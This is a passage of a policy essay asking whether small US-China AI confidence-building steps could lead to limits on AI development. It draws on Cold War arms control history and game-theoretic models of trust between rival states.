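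Meanwhile, the political talks stopped and started for other reasons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a complete test ban from 1977 to 1980 without finishing, and Ronald Reagan's administration declined to resume the talks, but the experts kept meeting. In ADST's oral history *Long Incomplete Road Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2016), the American negotiator Stephen Ledogar recalls that most participants at the Geneva conference wanted to discuss testing, but for a long time his own government did not.

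After the Cold War ended, the US Congress passed a law in late 1992 that pushed Washington towards a nuclear test ban. The UN General Assembly called unanimously for negotiations in late 1993. Talks opened in January 1994 and moved ahead seriously after countries extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026).

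So the group's expertise became useful only once politics changed. The negotiating mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, required diplomats to take the group's work into account. Ringdal (1996), who had been the group's scientific secretary, called seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four detection technologies and gave the group much of the credit. Governments finished the treaty in 1996, less than three years after talks began.

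Without the group, governments might have spent those years arguing about stations and lost their chance, since the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) describes more than a decade of political and institutional obstacles to the treaty's entry into force, which still has not happened. This history supports a modest version of the stepping-stone view. Technical work did little to make governments want a ban, but it probably made one easier to conclude once they did.

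### What joint AI work could lead to

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that in AI safety China has been the largest foreign partner of American researchers since 2017. Cooperation between the two governments has been much more limited. Joint papers evidently do not lead to official agreements by themselves, although they may produce people whom both governments can consult.

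Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of joint safety research would be least dangerous for rivals. They consider four risks:

- the work might make AI more capable everywhere;
- it might help the rival more than oneself;
- it might expose other secrets important to national security;
- it might give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They judge it easier to cooperate on verification research and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves). Verification research can focus on confirming claims the parties have already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Shared computing clusters could also be used to build dangerous systems. Evaluators often develop ways to get the best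 performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same methods to improve its own.

All of these areas carry some risk, and Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against the harder ones. Inspectors at a data centre might learn about its security. A partner might build a flaw into a verification tool in order to cheat later. Developers could reduce that danger by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find faults.

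The American agenda for the SI Dialogue spans more than one of these categories. Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing is close to protocol writing, as long as officials only compare procedures. If they began testing each other's models, that would be evaluation, which is harder. Sheehan's example of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens is especially delicate because it involves knowledge about weapons.

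Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits to later research, so the easiest area to start in may not be the most likely to lead to restraint. Whether an area leads to restraint depends on what the work would require next and who would want to continue it.

Incident reports would create fairly strong functional pressure, but mainly to share more information. The two governments would need a common definition of an incident, which Bucknall and colleagues include among the protocols suitable for cooperation. After a serious report, the receiving government would want to know the cause and whether its own country's models could fail in the same way, which might require technical records from the developer. Security agencies would benefit from this sharing, as would companies harmed by other people's models, such as Hugging Face, but developers would have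 reason to resist it. The governments could exchange good reports for years without slowing AI development.

Shared evaluations come closer to a limit. If both countries used the same test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, officials would soon have to ask what should happen to a model that failed. Barring its release until it passed would be a form of restraint. Such a rule would give test organisations more work and influence, and give companies with safer models an advantage over competitors. However, each government could decide its own response to a failure and would be tempted to favour a pass mark that its own companies could meet. Lewis's complaint about Chinese thresholds in weapons talks would apply to both sides.

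Verification tools do the least on their own to bring about political restraint. A reliable way to measure the computing power used in training does not oblige anyone to cap it, just as good seismology did not oblige anyone to stop nuclear testing. But if governments later wanted a cap, they would need such a tool immediately, and having one would prevent opponents from arguing that compliance can't be checked. The case for starting early is stronger than it was for seismology, because the Group of Scientific Experts had two decades to prepare, while AI developers release new models every few months. A serious accident could create the political will for a limit before anyone had built a way to verify it.

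The political route looks less promising. In the United States, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* already want tools for slowing AI development and could press for more. But Haas based his theory on democracies in which unions, companies and parties could lobby openly. Chinese researchers can advise their government, but they have much less freedom to campaign against its policy. Haas also expected the staff of shared institutions to push for further cooperation, and the United States and China have announced no joint staff for AI.

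## Can small agreements show whether a rival can be trusted with larger ones?

A small agreement could lead to a larger one even if no company, union or joint staff pushed for it, because each government can watch how the other behaves when it has a chance to cheat. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* therefore recommends making agreements step by step, so that each side can test the other's good faith at limited risk. If the United States and China honored an agreement on accident warnings for a few years, perhaps they could then risk a limit on AI development.

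Unfortunately, a government that plans to cheat on the larger agreement can recognize that the smaller one is a test. Economists and political scientists have modeled this problem with two types of rival. An honest rival would rather keep an agreement than exploit it, if the other side keeps it too. An *opportunist* joins an agreement intending to break it when that benefits it. Each government knows its own type but can only guess the other's.

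### Partnerships that start small

The economist Joel Watson modelled partnerships in which two parties jointly decide how much to put at stake, and each then repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or betray the other. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson found that partners generally begin with little at stake and raise it over time. This way, two honest partners can end up cooperating however pessimistic they were at first.

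Low stakes limit what an honest party can lose. Starting small can also expose a cheat, as long as the stakes rise slowly. An opportunist who waits for a bigger deal before cheating risks the partnership ending first, perhaps because the partner is an opportunist too. If the next deal is only slightly bigger, waiting isn't worth that risk, so the opportunist cheats early, while the damage is small. A summary of this research on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives arms reductions and troop withdrawals as examples. Countries rarely make one huge agreement quickly, because a country that kept its side would face disaster if the other cheated.

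In Watson's model, the best plans quickly reveal which of the two types a partner is, but this takes longer if the partners can renegotiate as they go. Governments can nearly always renegotiate, which is one reason to expect slower results from diplomacy.

### Costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how states reassure each other with *costly signals*, acts that a state with hostile intentions would lose too much by imitating. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) mainly shows that reassurance can work if trustworthy states will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

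*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains why Kydd expected this to be true. Both types of state lose equally if a rival exploits their cooperation. But an opportunist who cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit the rival, which an honest state doesn't want, so the opportunist loses more by cooperating.

In Kydd's two-round model, whether the first round separates honest states from opportunists depends on how much is at stake. If very little is at stake, opportunists cooperate too, hoping to cheat in the second round. If too much is at stake, even honest states won't risk cooperating. Between these extremes there is a range in which honest states cooperate and opportunists don't. Kydd showed that such a range exists however little the two states trust each other, although distrustful states need to start with smaller stakes. *Offensive realists*, who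 think states have to assume the worst about their rivals, reply that real governments will rarely be in that range.

The Soviet Union made a concession of roughly the right kind while negotiating the 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), the Soviets stopped insisting on a combined deal that also covered strategic arms and missile defence, and then agreed to eliminate their newly deployed SS-23 missiles. Losing those missiles would have hurt a government planning to attack Western Europe much more than one that mainly wanted to end the arms race. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev hoped to conclude a larger treaty halving strategic offensive weapons before President Reagan left office, but the two countries did not sign that treaty until 1991, more than two years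 after Reagan's departure.

### Starting small in the laboratory

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, had 110 students at the University of Wisconsin play 1,100 two-round games for money, each between two strangers. In each round, a player could either take some points or give the partner three times as many. A player earned more by taking, whatever the partner did, but both players earned more if they both gave than if they both took. The total at stake was the same in every game, but a computer varied how much of it came in the second round.

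Pairs earned more when they started with small stakes than when the first round had none. They averaged 32.7 points when 60% of the stakes came in the second round, compared with 24.2 when all of them did. Andreoni and Samuelson estimated that the best split put about one-third of the stakes in the first round and two-thirds in the second.

However, early cooperation was a poor guide to later cooperation. When the first round carried only a tenth of the stakes, players cooperated 78% of the time in that round and 8% of the time in the second. Of the 232 games in which both rounds had something at stake and both players cooperated in the first, both cooperated again in 26. The experiment was harsher than diplomacy in one respect, because no player met the same partner twice, so nobody could punish a betrayal in the second round.

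*Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) reports a later experiment in which the players chose the split. Both players named the amount they wanted at stake in the first round, and the computer picked one of the two answers. In the main sessions, 44 people played 20 games each. In the first six games, 36% tended to start small, compared with 54% in the last six. The most profitable split was almost the same as in the earlier experiment.

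In the second half of these sessions, pairs also earned about 19% more from fairly even splits when players had chosen the split than when the computer had. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that the choice taught players something about their partner's character. Governments might also learn something from what a rival proposes, before anyone signs. But an opportunist could propose a serious first deal and then stall.

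Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory more directly with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates. Honest players earned $1 when both sides cooperated and 67 cents when they exploited a cooperative partner. For opportunists, the two amounts were reversed. Everyone knew whether the chance of meeting an honest partner was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round was worth from one-fifth to twice as much as the second.

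When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60% of cooperative moves came from honest players. Roughly half of all players were honest, so a partner's cooperation at such low stakes was weak evidence that the partner was honest. When the first round was worth double the second, nearly 85% of cooperative moves came from honest players, but honest players cooperated less often because they had more to lose.

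As Kydd predicted, pairs of honest players did best with intermediate stakes, but even then both players cooperated in the second round only a little over 40% of the time. Pairs who began with low trust failed 60–80% of the time at these stakes. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced officials might play better than students, but the results give some support to the offensive realists.

A state may need some trust in its rival before it will send a costly signal. Wheeler, Baker and Considine argue in *Trust or verification?* that Gorbachev had to change his beliefs about Reagan before he could accept strict verification in the INF Treaty.

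### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers can show how much a small deal has to reveal. Suppose a large AI agreement is worth +10 to a state if its rival keeps it, −30 if the rival cheats and 0 if nobody signs. If *p* is the chance that the rival is honest, signing is worth

10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30.

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than 0.75. The state thinks *p* is 0.5, so it refuses.

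Now suppose that the two states sign a small deal first and the rival keeps it. An honest rival would certainly have done so. Let *s* be the chance that an opportunist would have kept it too. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the chance that the rival is honest becomes

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

The top of the fraction is the chance that the rival is honest and keeps the deal, and the bottom is the chance that a rival of either type keeps it. If the initial probability that the rival is honest is 0.5, the updated probability is 1/(1 + *s*), which reaches 0.75 only if *s* is at most 1/3.

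| Chance that an opportunist keeps the small deal (*s*) | Chance that the rival is honest, once it has kept the deal | Value of then signing the large deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | +6.4 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | −5.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | −8.9 |

If *s* is 0.9, the state learns almost nothing and should still refuse the large deal. More deals of the same kind may add little, because an opportunist who has a reason to keep the first deal probably has the same reason to keep the next ten. If each deal were an independent test, eleven kept in a row would raise *p* above 0.75.

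### Why an opportunist would wait

The usual reason for an opportunist to keep a small deal is the prospect of a larger one. Suppose it could gain 2 now by cheating on the small deal, which would end any hope of a larger one, or 20 later by cheating on the large deal. It does better by waiting if the chance of getting the large deal, discounted for the delay, is above a tenth. For example, if it sees a 30% chance of the large deal and values a gain that far away at half its size, the discounted chance is 15%, so it would wait.

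If every opportunist waited, though, keeping the small deal would prove nothing, so the other state would refuse the large one and the opportunists would have waited for nothing. In the game's stable outcome with these numbers, opportunists keep the small deal a third of the time, and the other state signs the large one just often enough to make the discounted chance a tenth. The other state gains nothing on average from the large deal, because seeing the small one kept raises *p* only to the point where signing and refusing are equally good.

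A bigger first deal would expose more cheats. If cheating on it gained 8, an opportunist would wait only if the discounted chance of a larger deal later were above 40%. But the honest state would also lose more if its rival cheated, so it might not sign.

Another answer is Watson's slow climb, in which the stakes rise gradually. If the gain from cheating grew by half from one deal to the next, a rival planning to cheat would gain by waiting only if the chance of the next deal happening, discounted for the delay, was above two-thirds. Raising the gain from 2 to 20 at that rate would take about six further deals. Governments might not have time for that many before AI became too capable for a limit to help.

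### Hotlines and joint statements

Almost no state has a reason to cheat on a hotline agreement or a joint statement. A state racing to build AI can answer warnings about rogue models, or repeat that humans should control AI, without delaying any training runs. Even an opportunist with no hope of a larger deal has little to gain by breaking such promises, so *s* is close to 1.

The US-China incident channel is a particularly weak test, since neither government has promised to use it. Neither government can learn from the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons whether the other keeps its word, because they can't check each other's conduct.

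A state can be completely honest in its use of a hotline while developing AI as fast as it can. If the United States and China both answered every call for ten years, each would have good evidence that the other answers calls, but much less evidence about whether it would honour a limit on training AI models.

Scholars who want the United States and China to reassure each other often recommend easy steps. Kai He (2025), in *US-China Reassurance*, would begin with relatively low-risk public commitments, then move on to military restraint, shared norms and formal institutions. Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, notes that most of the easier steps on her list require little more than statements by leaders. She hopes they would create the conditions for harder ones. Both scholars mainly want to prevent a war, and suspicious leaders are more likely to take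 easy steps. But because these steps are easy, they reveal little about a rival's intentions.

Freeman also judged that the United States had a lot to lose by seeking an agreement on military AI, partly because Trump might look soft on Xi, while China had little to lose by joining talks on the subject. American willingness to talk does show that a president wants the talks enough to accept criticism. But it is weak evidence that the president would keep an agreement, because the criticism would hurt a president who planned to cheat about as much as one who didn't. A convincing signal has to hurt a state that plans to cheat more than an honest one, as giving up useful missiles did in 1987. In AI, that might mean accepting inspectors or giving up computing power.

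Rewarding a rival for keeping a small agreement can make that agreement an even weaker test of trustworthiness. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a tension between getting a rival to cooperate now and building long-term trust. If Washington eased its chip controls whenever China kept a safety agreement, China would have a strong reason to keep it whatever its intentions. Compliance would increase, but American officials would learn less from it about whether China could be trusted with a larger agreement.

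### What cheap agreements can still teach

An agreement that is easy to keep is more informative when a rival breaks it than when the rival keeps it. Suppose an honest government would keep a hotline agreement 98% of the time, failing occasionally through confusion or bad luck, and an opportunist would keep it 90% of the time. If the rival keeps the agreement, *p*, the probability that it is honest, rises from 0.5 to only 0.52. If the rival breaks it, *p* falls to 0.17. So a hotline agreement could give a useful warning against signing something larger, even though it could never give much reassurance.

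Actual breaches are harder to interpret. Freeman writes that China has often cut off military hotlines or declined to use them during crises, and that these hotlines are often among the first things affected when China is upset about American policy on Taiwan. A government might ignore a call to protest over Taiwan and still intend to honour an AI agreement. If honest governments ignore calls nearly as often as opportunistic ones do, an unanswered call doesn't reveal much either.

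Governments also learn procedures from small agreements, which may be more useful than anything they learn about each other's intentions. In the illustration, the state needs to be more than 75% confident because it loses 30 if the rival cheats. Suppose both governments learned from joint technical work how to detect violations early, and this cut the loss to 10. The state would then need to be just over 50% confident, so a rise from 50% to 53% would be enough. The seismologists who prepared for the nuclear test ban helped in this way. But the small agreement has to involve skills that the larger one will need, and staffing a hotline, for example, doesn't involve measuring the computing power used in a foreign data centre.

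In the models, a rival's type is also fixed, but real governments' intentions and leaders can change. A Western official who judged the Soviet Union in 1987 by its conduct ten years earlier would have been too pessimistic. By then Gorbachev had released dissidents from internal exile and eased emigration for persecuted Soviet Jews, and these decisions increased Western trust even though no agreement required them. Small agreements might even help change a rival's intentions, if the learning route to spillover works.

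Governments can also become less cooperative. Freeman points to Trump's habit of changing course quickly and thinks China might hesitate to invest in diplomacy he could abandon. Even if Trump kept every promise, his term ends in January 2029, and Chinese officials would then have to judge a successor who hadn't made those promises.

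## Did confidence-building between the superpowers lead to arms limits?

Between 1963 and 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, promised to report nuclear accidents and warned each other of military exercises. They also signed treaties that limited their weapons. The easy measures often came first, and people who want AI talks cite them. A proposal in Lawfare would model an AI hotline on US-Soviet agreements from 1963 and 1971. *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals* (Ashford 2021) counts confidence-building measures as a successful part of American Cold War strategy.

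But a hotline can come before a treaty without helping to bring it about. Finding out whether it helped requires looking at who negotiated each agreement and what restarted stalled talks.

### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, one letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. The two governments responded with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), signed on 20 June, which created a teleprinter line between the capitals for emergencies. According to FAS's *Hotline*, the American negotiators had in mind a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. The *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963) describes the line as a "first step" and expresses the hope that "other more encompassing measures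 will follow."

Less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, the two superpowers and Britain signed an arms limit. The partial test ban of 5 August forbade nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The hotline can't have contributed much to the ban, even though the dates of these two agreements fit the stepping-stone view better than those of any other pair in this history. Formal talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and Kennedy announced the decisive Moscow round on 10 June, ten days before the superpowers signed the hotline memorandum.

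The missile crisis more likely produced both the confidence-building and the arms limits. China Focus' *Finding Firmer Ground* dates substantive efforts to reduce nuclear risk from the crisis, and the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* describes Kennedy and his advisers as deeply moved by it. The three nuclear powers had refrained from testing since late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union ended that pause with two days' notice in 1961 and then exploded 30 bombs in the atmosphere within 60 days. The same governments still signed a test ban treaty two years later.

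### Three inspections or seven

Kennedy had wanted a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismology alone could not yet verify compliance, so his negotiators asked for the right to inspect suspicious sites. In 1961 they wanted 12 to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. By early 1963 Kennedy had come down to seven, while Khrushchev offered two or three.

Some participants thought five visits was the obvious compromise, but neither leader proposed it. Kennedy expected opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit at home by offering three. The argument over numbers also obscured other disagreements. The Soviets would accept three automatic seismic stations, while the Americans wanted eight to ten, and the two sides had not settled what inspectors could do on site. A deal on five visits might well have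 failed over those details.

The numbers three and seven were chosen for political reasons, much as the number of monitoring stations had been in 1958. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects similar arguments over limits on AI. Opponents could present any conceivable way of cheating as proof that such limits can't be verified.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow three inspections, saying the West would use them to spy. He instead offered a ban that excluded underground tests, a proposal his government had rejected the year before. The negotiators then needed only ten days to reach agreement, because this ban required no inspectors.

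Kennedy had to pay for the treaty at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, supported it only after he accepted four safeguards. He promised to:

- run a comprehensive and continuing programme of underground tests;
- keep the weapons laboratories strong;
- stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere;
- improve the means of detecting Soviet tests.

He and his successors kept the first promise. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 1,030 American and 715 Soviet tests, most of them after the treaty.

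| | Tests before August 1963 | Average per year | Tests after | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | about 330 | 18 | about 700 | 24 |
| Soviet Union | about 220 | 16 | about 495 | 18 |

These averages depend on the years chosen. The earlier period includes the pause of 1958–61, which lowers its average, and a burst of testing in 1962, when the Americans hurried partly because they expected a ban. The United States carried out nearly 100 tests that year, then about 45 a year from 1964 to 1969. Soviet tests fell from 79 to about 16 a year. So testing slowed from its 1962 peak, but over the long run each country tested more often than before.

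The treaty therefore redirected the competition in testing more than it reduced it, but it was still worth having. The tests of 1961 and 1962 had included a 57-megaton Soviet bomb, and fallout from such explosions endangered people everywhere. Most of that danger went away once the superpowers moved their tests underground.

Fallout was also the main reason the public cared about testing. The National Academies' history concludes that the treaty reduced the pressure for a complete ban, and that governments made little serious effort to negotiate one for the next 14 years. This is good evidence for the cover view. Western governments could check compliance with the treaty, but it had much the same effect they had feared from promises nobody could check. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, they worried that such promises would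 give the public "illusions of secure progress toward disarmament."

It's less clear that the partial ban prevented a complete one. In July 1963 the governments were too far apart to agree on inspections quickly, so the choice that summer was probably between a partial ban and none. The treaty's preamble also committed its parties to seek an end to all tests. In 1988 six countries without nuclear weapons tried to use the treaty's amendment procedure to turn it into a complete ban. The United States said it would block any such change, and the conference the six countries had forced achieved nothing.

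### The accident agreement came out of the arms talks

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, opened in November 1969 and led to the first limits on long-range nuclear weapons. The hotline had little to do with their origins. Arms Control Wonk's *How arms control was invented* traces the first US-Soviet conversation about how missile defences affect offensive weapons to a June 1967 meeting between President Lyndon Johnson and Premier Alexei Kosygin. By the time formal talks began, the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. Both countries could also count each other's missile silos from satellites, so they no longer had to settle the dispute over inspectors that Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to resolve.

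Freeman lists the usual explanations for the superpowers' willingness to reassure each other: they had reached rough parity, the Cuban crisis had frightened their publics, and both saw Mao's China as a possible threat. These explanations concern politics and the military balance, and would have applied even without the teleprinter hotline.

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two confidence-building agreements. The first moved their hotline to satellites. The second, the Accidents Measures Agreement, required each country to tell the other at once about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Eight months later, in May 1972, they signed SALT I, which consisted of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a five-year freeze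 on missile launchers.

The arms talks produced the accident agreement, even though it came before the arms limits. The official history printed with the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) records that one working group of the SALT delegations negotiated the hotline upgrade and another dealt with accidents. These early results may have helped keep the larger talks going, but the two governments had already announced their breakthrough on the main issues in May 1971, four months before they signed either measure.

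The officials who agreed in 1971 to report accidents were already negotiating over weapons, while American and Chinese officials have no such negotiation alongside their incident channel. This difference matters for anyone who uses 1971 as a model for AI.

### More warheads on the same missiles

SALT I did restrain missile defences. With the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in force, the race to build them that many people had expected did not happen. The freeze on offensive missiles was much weaker. It capped launchers but not the warheads each missile could carry, and by then a single missile could carry several, each aimed at a different target.

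During the 1970s, the number of American strategic warheads, those meant for long-range attack, roughly doubled to about 10,000. The Soviet number more than tripled, from around 2,000 to well over 6,000. The total Soviet stockpile, which included shorter-range weapons, grew from about 12,000 warheads to about 30,000, while the American total fell from 26,000 to 24,000 as the army and navy retired old weapons. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the two countries eventually built about 97% of the roughly 125,000 nuclear warheads built worldwide.

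SALT did not cause this growth. The United States had flight-tested missiles with several warheads in 1968 and begun to deploy them in 1970. That year each government proposed banning them, but on terms the other was almost sure to refuse. But once SALT fixed the number of missiles, adding warheads became the obvious way to keep building. Melvin Laird, the US Defense Secretary, also made his support for SALT I depend on funding for a new missile submarine and a new bomber. As in 1963, the military accepted a limit on one activity in return for a promise that it could continue others.

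The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is harder to call a limit. It banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the National Academies, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had a summit coming up, the next SALT treaty was not ready, and Nixon wanted a success to offset the Watergate scandal. The negotiators chose a threshold high enough to avoid every hard question about verification and to allow considerable testing.

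Supporters hoped that governments would lower the threshold as their confidence grew. Critics expected a formal threshold to become hard to remove. The critics' prediction was more accurate, since the threshold stayed at 150 kilotons until the complete ban of 1996. But a companion treaty in 1976, on explosions for purposes such as digging canals, provided for foreign observers with instruments at some explosions, which was more than the Soviet Union had ever agreed to in writing.

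### How détente ended

*Détente*, the easing of US-Soviet tension that began around 1969, was over by the end of the 1970s. In 1975 the Soviet Union armed one side in Angola's civil war and helped bring in Cuban troops. In 1977 and 1978 it did the same for Ethiopia in a war with Somalia over the Ogaden region. American officials had hoped that arms agreements would make Moscow more cautious in such conflicts. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, later said of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that "SALT lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden."

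Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It allowed each country 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, falling later to 2,250, and for the first time limited the number of missiles with several warheads. The treaty was already in trouble in the US Senate when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter protested to Brezhnev over the hotline, and in January he asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. It never came to a vote. Talks on a complete test ban, which had made real progress since 1977, faltered at the same time.

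The hotline worked as designed in that crisis, but it made no difference to the invasion or the treaty. The limits outlasted the friendly relations. Both governments said they would respect SALT II without ratifying it, and they more or less did until President Ronald Reagan abandoned it in 1986. By then each country had planned its forces around the limits and had some interest in the other staying within them.

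### From Helsinki to Stockholm

The European measures are a better example of small steps that grew. In August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which called on governments to announce large military exercises in advance, since preparations for a surprise attack can look much like an exercise. In 1986, the same states agreed on much stricter rules in Stockholm.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
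| --- | --- | --- |
| Exercises that required notice | more than 25,000 troops | at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | a strip 250 km deep along its European borders | everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | only if the host chose to invite them | compulsory from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | none | up to three a year in each country, with no right to refuse |

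Under the Stockholm rules, inspectors could enter a country within 36 hours of asking and stay for 48 hours, inspecting from the ground or the air. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Governments also promised not to hold exercises of more than 75,000 troops unless they had announced them roughly two years ahead. This was a mild limit on military activity, which shows that confidence-building and restraint can overlap.

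The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe followed in November 1990. It allowed each alliance, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Governments had to list their weapons and where they kept them, and admit a quota of inspectors to check. By late 1995 they had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

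Over 15 years, governments went from voluntary notice to compulsory inspection and then to large-scale disarmament. If confidence-building ever led to arms limits, we should expect to see it in this period.

### What changed Soviet policy?

Helsinki certainly helped create the later talks. The signatories held follow-up conferences, and at the one in Madrid, which ended in 1983, they agreed that the next measures should be binding and verifiable and should cover the whole of Europe. Diplomats therefore arrived in Stockholm in January 1984 with a mandate and some experience of how the first rules had failed. In 1981, for example, the Soviet Union had announced an exercise of about 100,000 troops near Poland without giving its size.

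The Stockholm conference made no progress for two and a half years on inspection, which Soviet officials had long treated as a form of spying. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. At the end of August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, went to Stockholm to accept inspections, and the conference finished within a month. It is hard to credit eleven years of exercise notices with this change, because it came so soon after the change in Soviet leadership.

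The talks on cutting forces support the same conclusion. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had been meeting in Vienna since 1973 to negotiate troop cuts. They had a permanent forum and experienced delegations, but after 15 years they had reached no agreement. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw or disband 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks whatever the West did. New talks opened the following March and produced the 1990 treaty in 20 months.

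Some historians give more weight to economic strain. Western estimates put Soviet military spending at 15% of national output or higher, and the price of oil, a main Soviet export, collapsed in 1986. Both were good reasons to want smaller forces. But the economy had been weakening since the 1970s, and Brezhnev kept building up the military anyway. Economic strain also explains the cuts better than it explains the inspections, since letting American officers watch an exercise saves hardly any money. Probably the strain made a change of policy attractive and Gorbachev decided what kind of change to make.

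Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), a first-hand account by three physicists, gives scientists in both countries part of the credit for Gorbachev's ideas. In 1986, during a Soviet pause in testing, Gorbachev's government let an American team set up seismometers in Kazakhstan near its main test site, which Khrushchev would not have considered. This is an example of the learning route to spillover, although the scientists had been making their case for decades before a Soviet leader acted on it. People who took part in such efforts may also overrate them.

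The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) reports that short-range nuclear weapons, which no treaty covered, had fallen in number much more sharply than the strategic weapons that governments had spent 25 years negotiating about. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, and neither arranged inspections. Leaders who badly wanted reductions could make them without the usual preparation.

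The Helsinki and Stockholm measures were still of some use. Gorbachev could not have accepted inspections in Stockholm without a conference and a draft. By 1990 officers on both sides had spent three years visiting each other's exercises, and the new treaty required far more visits. As with the seismologists and the test ban, the earlier work seems to have made the agreement quicker to reach and more durable once a government wanted it.

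### Sceptics and supporters

Scholars began to examine these claims seriously in the 1990s, when Western governments were recommending the European model to the Middle East and Asia. In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, a 1996 Adelphi Paper, Marie-France Desjardins argued that such measures are harder to agree on than their promoters suggest and that their benefits are often doubtful. If rivals need some goodwill before they will sign a measure, the measure can't have created much of that goodwill. The European case fits her argument, since the strongest measures date from 1986 and later, when relations were already improving.

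The Canadian researcher James Macintosh took a middle position in *Confidence Building in the Arms Control Process*, also from 1996. He thought that negotiating confidence-building measures can help transform a hostile relationship, but only when conditions already favour change. That would explain why the same European forum achieved so little in 1981 and so much in 1986. The theory is hard to test, though, because people tend to recognise favourable conditions only after they have led to results.

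Ashford is more positive about these measures, but she is mostly answering a different question. She values them because they can lower tension while a state stays on guard in case its rival really is aggressive. A hotline could do that for 30 years without leading to a treaty. The Quincy Institute praises the superpowers' arms agreements for being narrow in scope but robust in verification. That fairly describes the 1990 treaty, but not the hotline, the accident agreement or the Helsinki notices, which had no verification.

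### What carries over to AI

As Freeman acknowledges, the United States and China mostly lack the conditions she lists for the superpowers. They have no nuclear parity, no shared enemy and no memory of anything like the Cuban missile crisis. The limits the superpowers agreed on have not lasted. Russia left the conventional forces treaty in 2023, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that the old treaty system can be rebuilt among three major nuclear powers with unresolved disputes, and describes agreements on AI in nuclear forces as more promising.

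Daley describes something close to a Helsinki rule for AI. Each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than an agreed amount of computing power and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to train less. This would demand more than the present incident channel, because governments would have to report their ordinary work as well as their accidents. Daley thinks rivals might accept it if neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A country that did expect this would have good reason to hide its largest runs, whereas no army in the 1970s could hope to win the Cold War by concealing one exercise.

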